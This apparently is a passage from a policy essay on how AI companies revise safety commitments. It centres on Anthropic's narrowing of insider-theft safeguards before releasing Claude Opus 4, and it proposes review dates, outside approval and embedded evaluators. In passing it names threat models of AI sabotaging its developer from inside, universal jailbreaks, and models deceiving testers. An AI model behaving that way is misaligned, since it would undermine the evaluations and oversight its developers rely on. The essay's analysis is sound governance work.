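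The definition of "sophisticated" covered anyone with continuing access to systems that process model weights, and anyone who could request temporary access. An engineer with no particular skill at theft could therefore count as sophisticated because of their job. Anthropic still had to guard against employees without such access.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that required this security. For chemical and biological weapons, it feared that many people would use a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to gain that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights. For AI able to replace an entry-level researcher, it mainly feared that the AI would sabotage the company from inside, which would not require theft.

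On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards. The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the safeguards but accused the company of quietly weakening its own requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025).

Anthropic's argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. Theft may be rarer than a jailbreak, but a company can fix a jailbreak and can't recover stolen weights, which the thief could share with thousands of people. The argument about automated research is weaker, because a rival company or state would have a strong reason to steal a model that can do research and might take fewer precautions with it.

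The timing is the best evidence of weakening. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, so it could have decided much earlier which insiders the safeguards had to stop. But the company may have learned only by building the defenses which ones were worth the cost.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing whether Anthropic's security met the old standard on 13 May. If it did, the company could have released the model first and changed the policy later. If it didn't, the new wording let Anthropic avoid a delay or a temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. The published log doesn't include an assessment against the old standard or the number of employees the change affected.

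The immediate danger was probably modest, since Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution before it was sure the model needed them. But the same uncertainty would be much more serious with a model that clearly needed them.

### Rules that nobody wrote in 2020

A harsher test of whether people have learned or merely grown used to a danger is a thought experiment in which they consider what if-then commitments they would have made in 2020. Its supporters propose that companies follow those commitments now. One might have required a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Supporters argue that models have since done this, or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers have agreed on safeguards and companies have put them in place.

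The experiment illustrates how behavior that would have alarmed many people in 2020 can seem ordinary after they have read about it for a few years, even if nobody has shown that it is safe.

But the rules of 2020 might have been mistaken. People may have assumed that an AI able to deceive its developers could also escape their control, but a fairly weak model can deceive someone in a test. Anthropic set an actual threshold for autonomous replication and reconsidered it after only a year. If it was right to do so, following the original rule would have produced a false alarm. Anyone who invents a 2020 rule today can also use hindsight to choose a limit that models have just exceeded.

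The experiment is more useful for questioning a revision than for setting policy. Reviewers can ask why people once considered a behavior dangerous and what evidence has since disproved that reason. If the only change is that the behavior has become common or the safeguard expensive, the company has weakened its policy. For deception, one original reason still applies, because a model that misleads its testers makes every capability evaluation less reliable. This risk justifies better tests and monitoring, and perhaps a pause if testers can no longer trust the results.

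### Protecting a policy from its authors

Fixed review dates make it harder to time a policy change to suit a product launch. If Anthropic could have loosened its policy only on 1 January and 1 July, it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old wording or wait until July. The dates should restrict only loosening, because an agency may need to tighten a trigger at any time.

Published reasons let outsiders find a bad change quickly, as Greenblatt did in nine days. But the reasons can be too brief to help. In May 2026, Anthropic said it had revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from that summary whether the threshold became stricter or looser, though Anthropic also published a marked-up copy. A better rule would require the company to state the direction of each change, the new evidence for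 it, and whether any current model was close to the threshold.

Requiring outsiders to approve changes gives stronger protection. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them. The company only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, but that power does not let it block changes to the policy. An independent panel that could block changes would need its own funding, or the company could influence it through the fees it paid.

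Loosening a safeguard should also be harder than tightening one, at least where missing a danger could kill many people and a false alarm would mainly cost money. For example, a company could tighten a safeguard the same day, but to loosen one it would have to publish its evidence, wait 60 days and get the panel's approval. It could not apply the looser safeguard to a model it was already testing. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have argued for its insider exception, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard.

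Companies may promise less in the first place if they know a safeguard will be hard to loosen later, and a mistaken safeguard could keep blocking useful research. A deadline for the panel's decision would reduce the delay, and legal minimum requirements would keep companies from promising too little.

None of these measures would show whether a company's security met its old standard on a particular day. Checking that requires someone independent inside the company. IFP recommends that CAISI place staff in frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects, see how the companies use unreleased models, and learn how seriously managers take risk. IFP wants CAISI to have at least 184 employees. Placing four in each of the seven American companies IFP names would take 28 people, or about 15% of that number.

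Embedded evaluators may come to share the views of the people they work beside, or hope to join a company that pays far more than the government. IFP also wants CAISI to be able to fund companies' safety work, for example by subsidizing computing for their safety teams, so CAISI could be both funding and evaluating the same companies. Moving evaluators to a different company every six months and barring them from taking a job at one for a year or two would help.

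Evaluators also need the right to publish, because outsiders could hardly check METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic once the company had removed much of the evidence. Version 2.2 left open whether the company had met its old standard before it changed the rule. An evaluator could answer that in one published sentence without revealing trade secrets.
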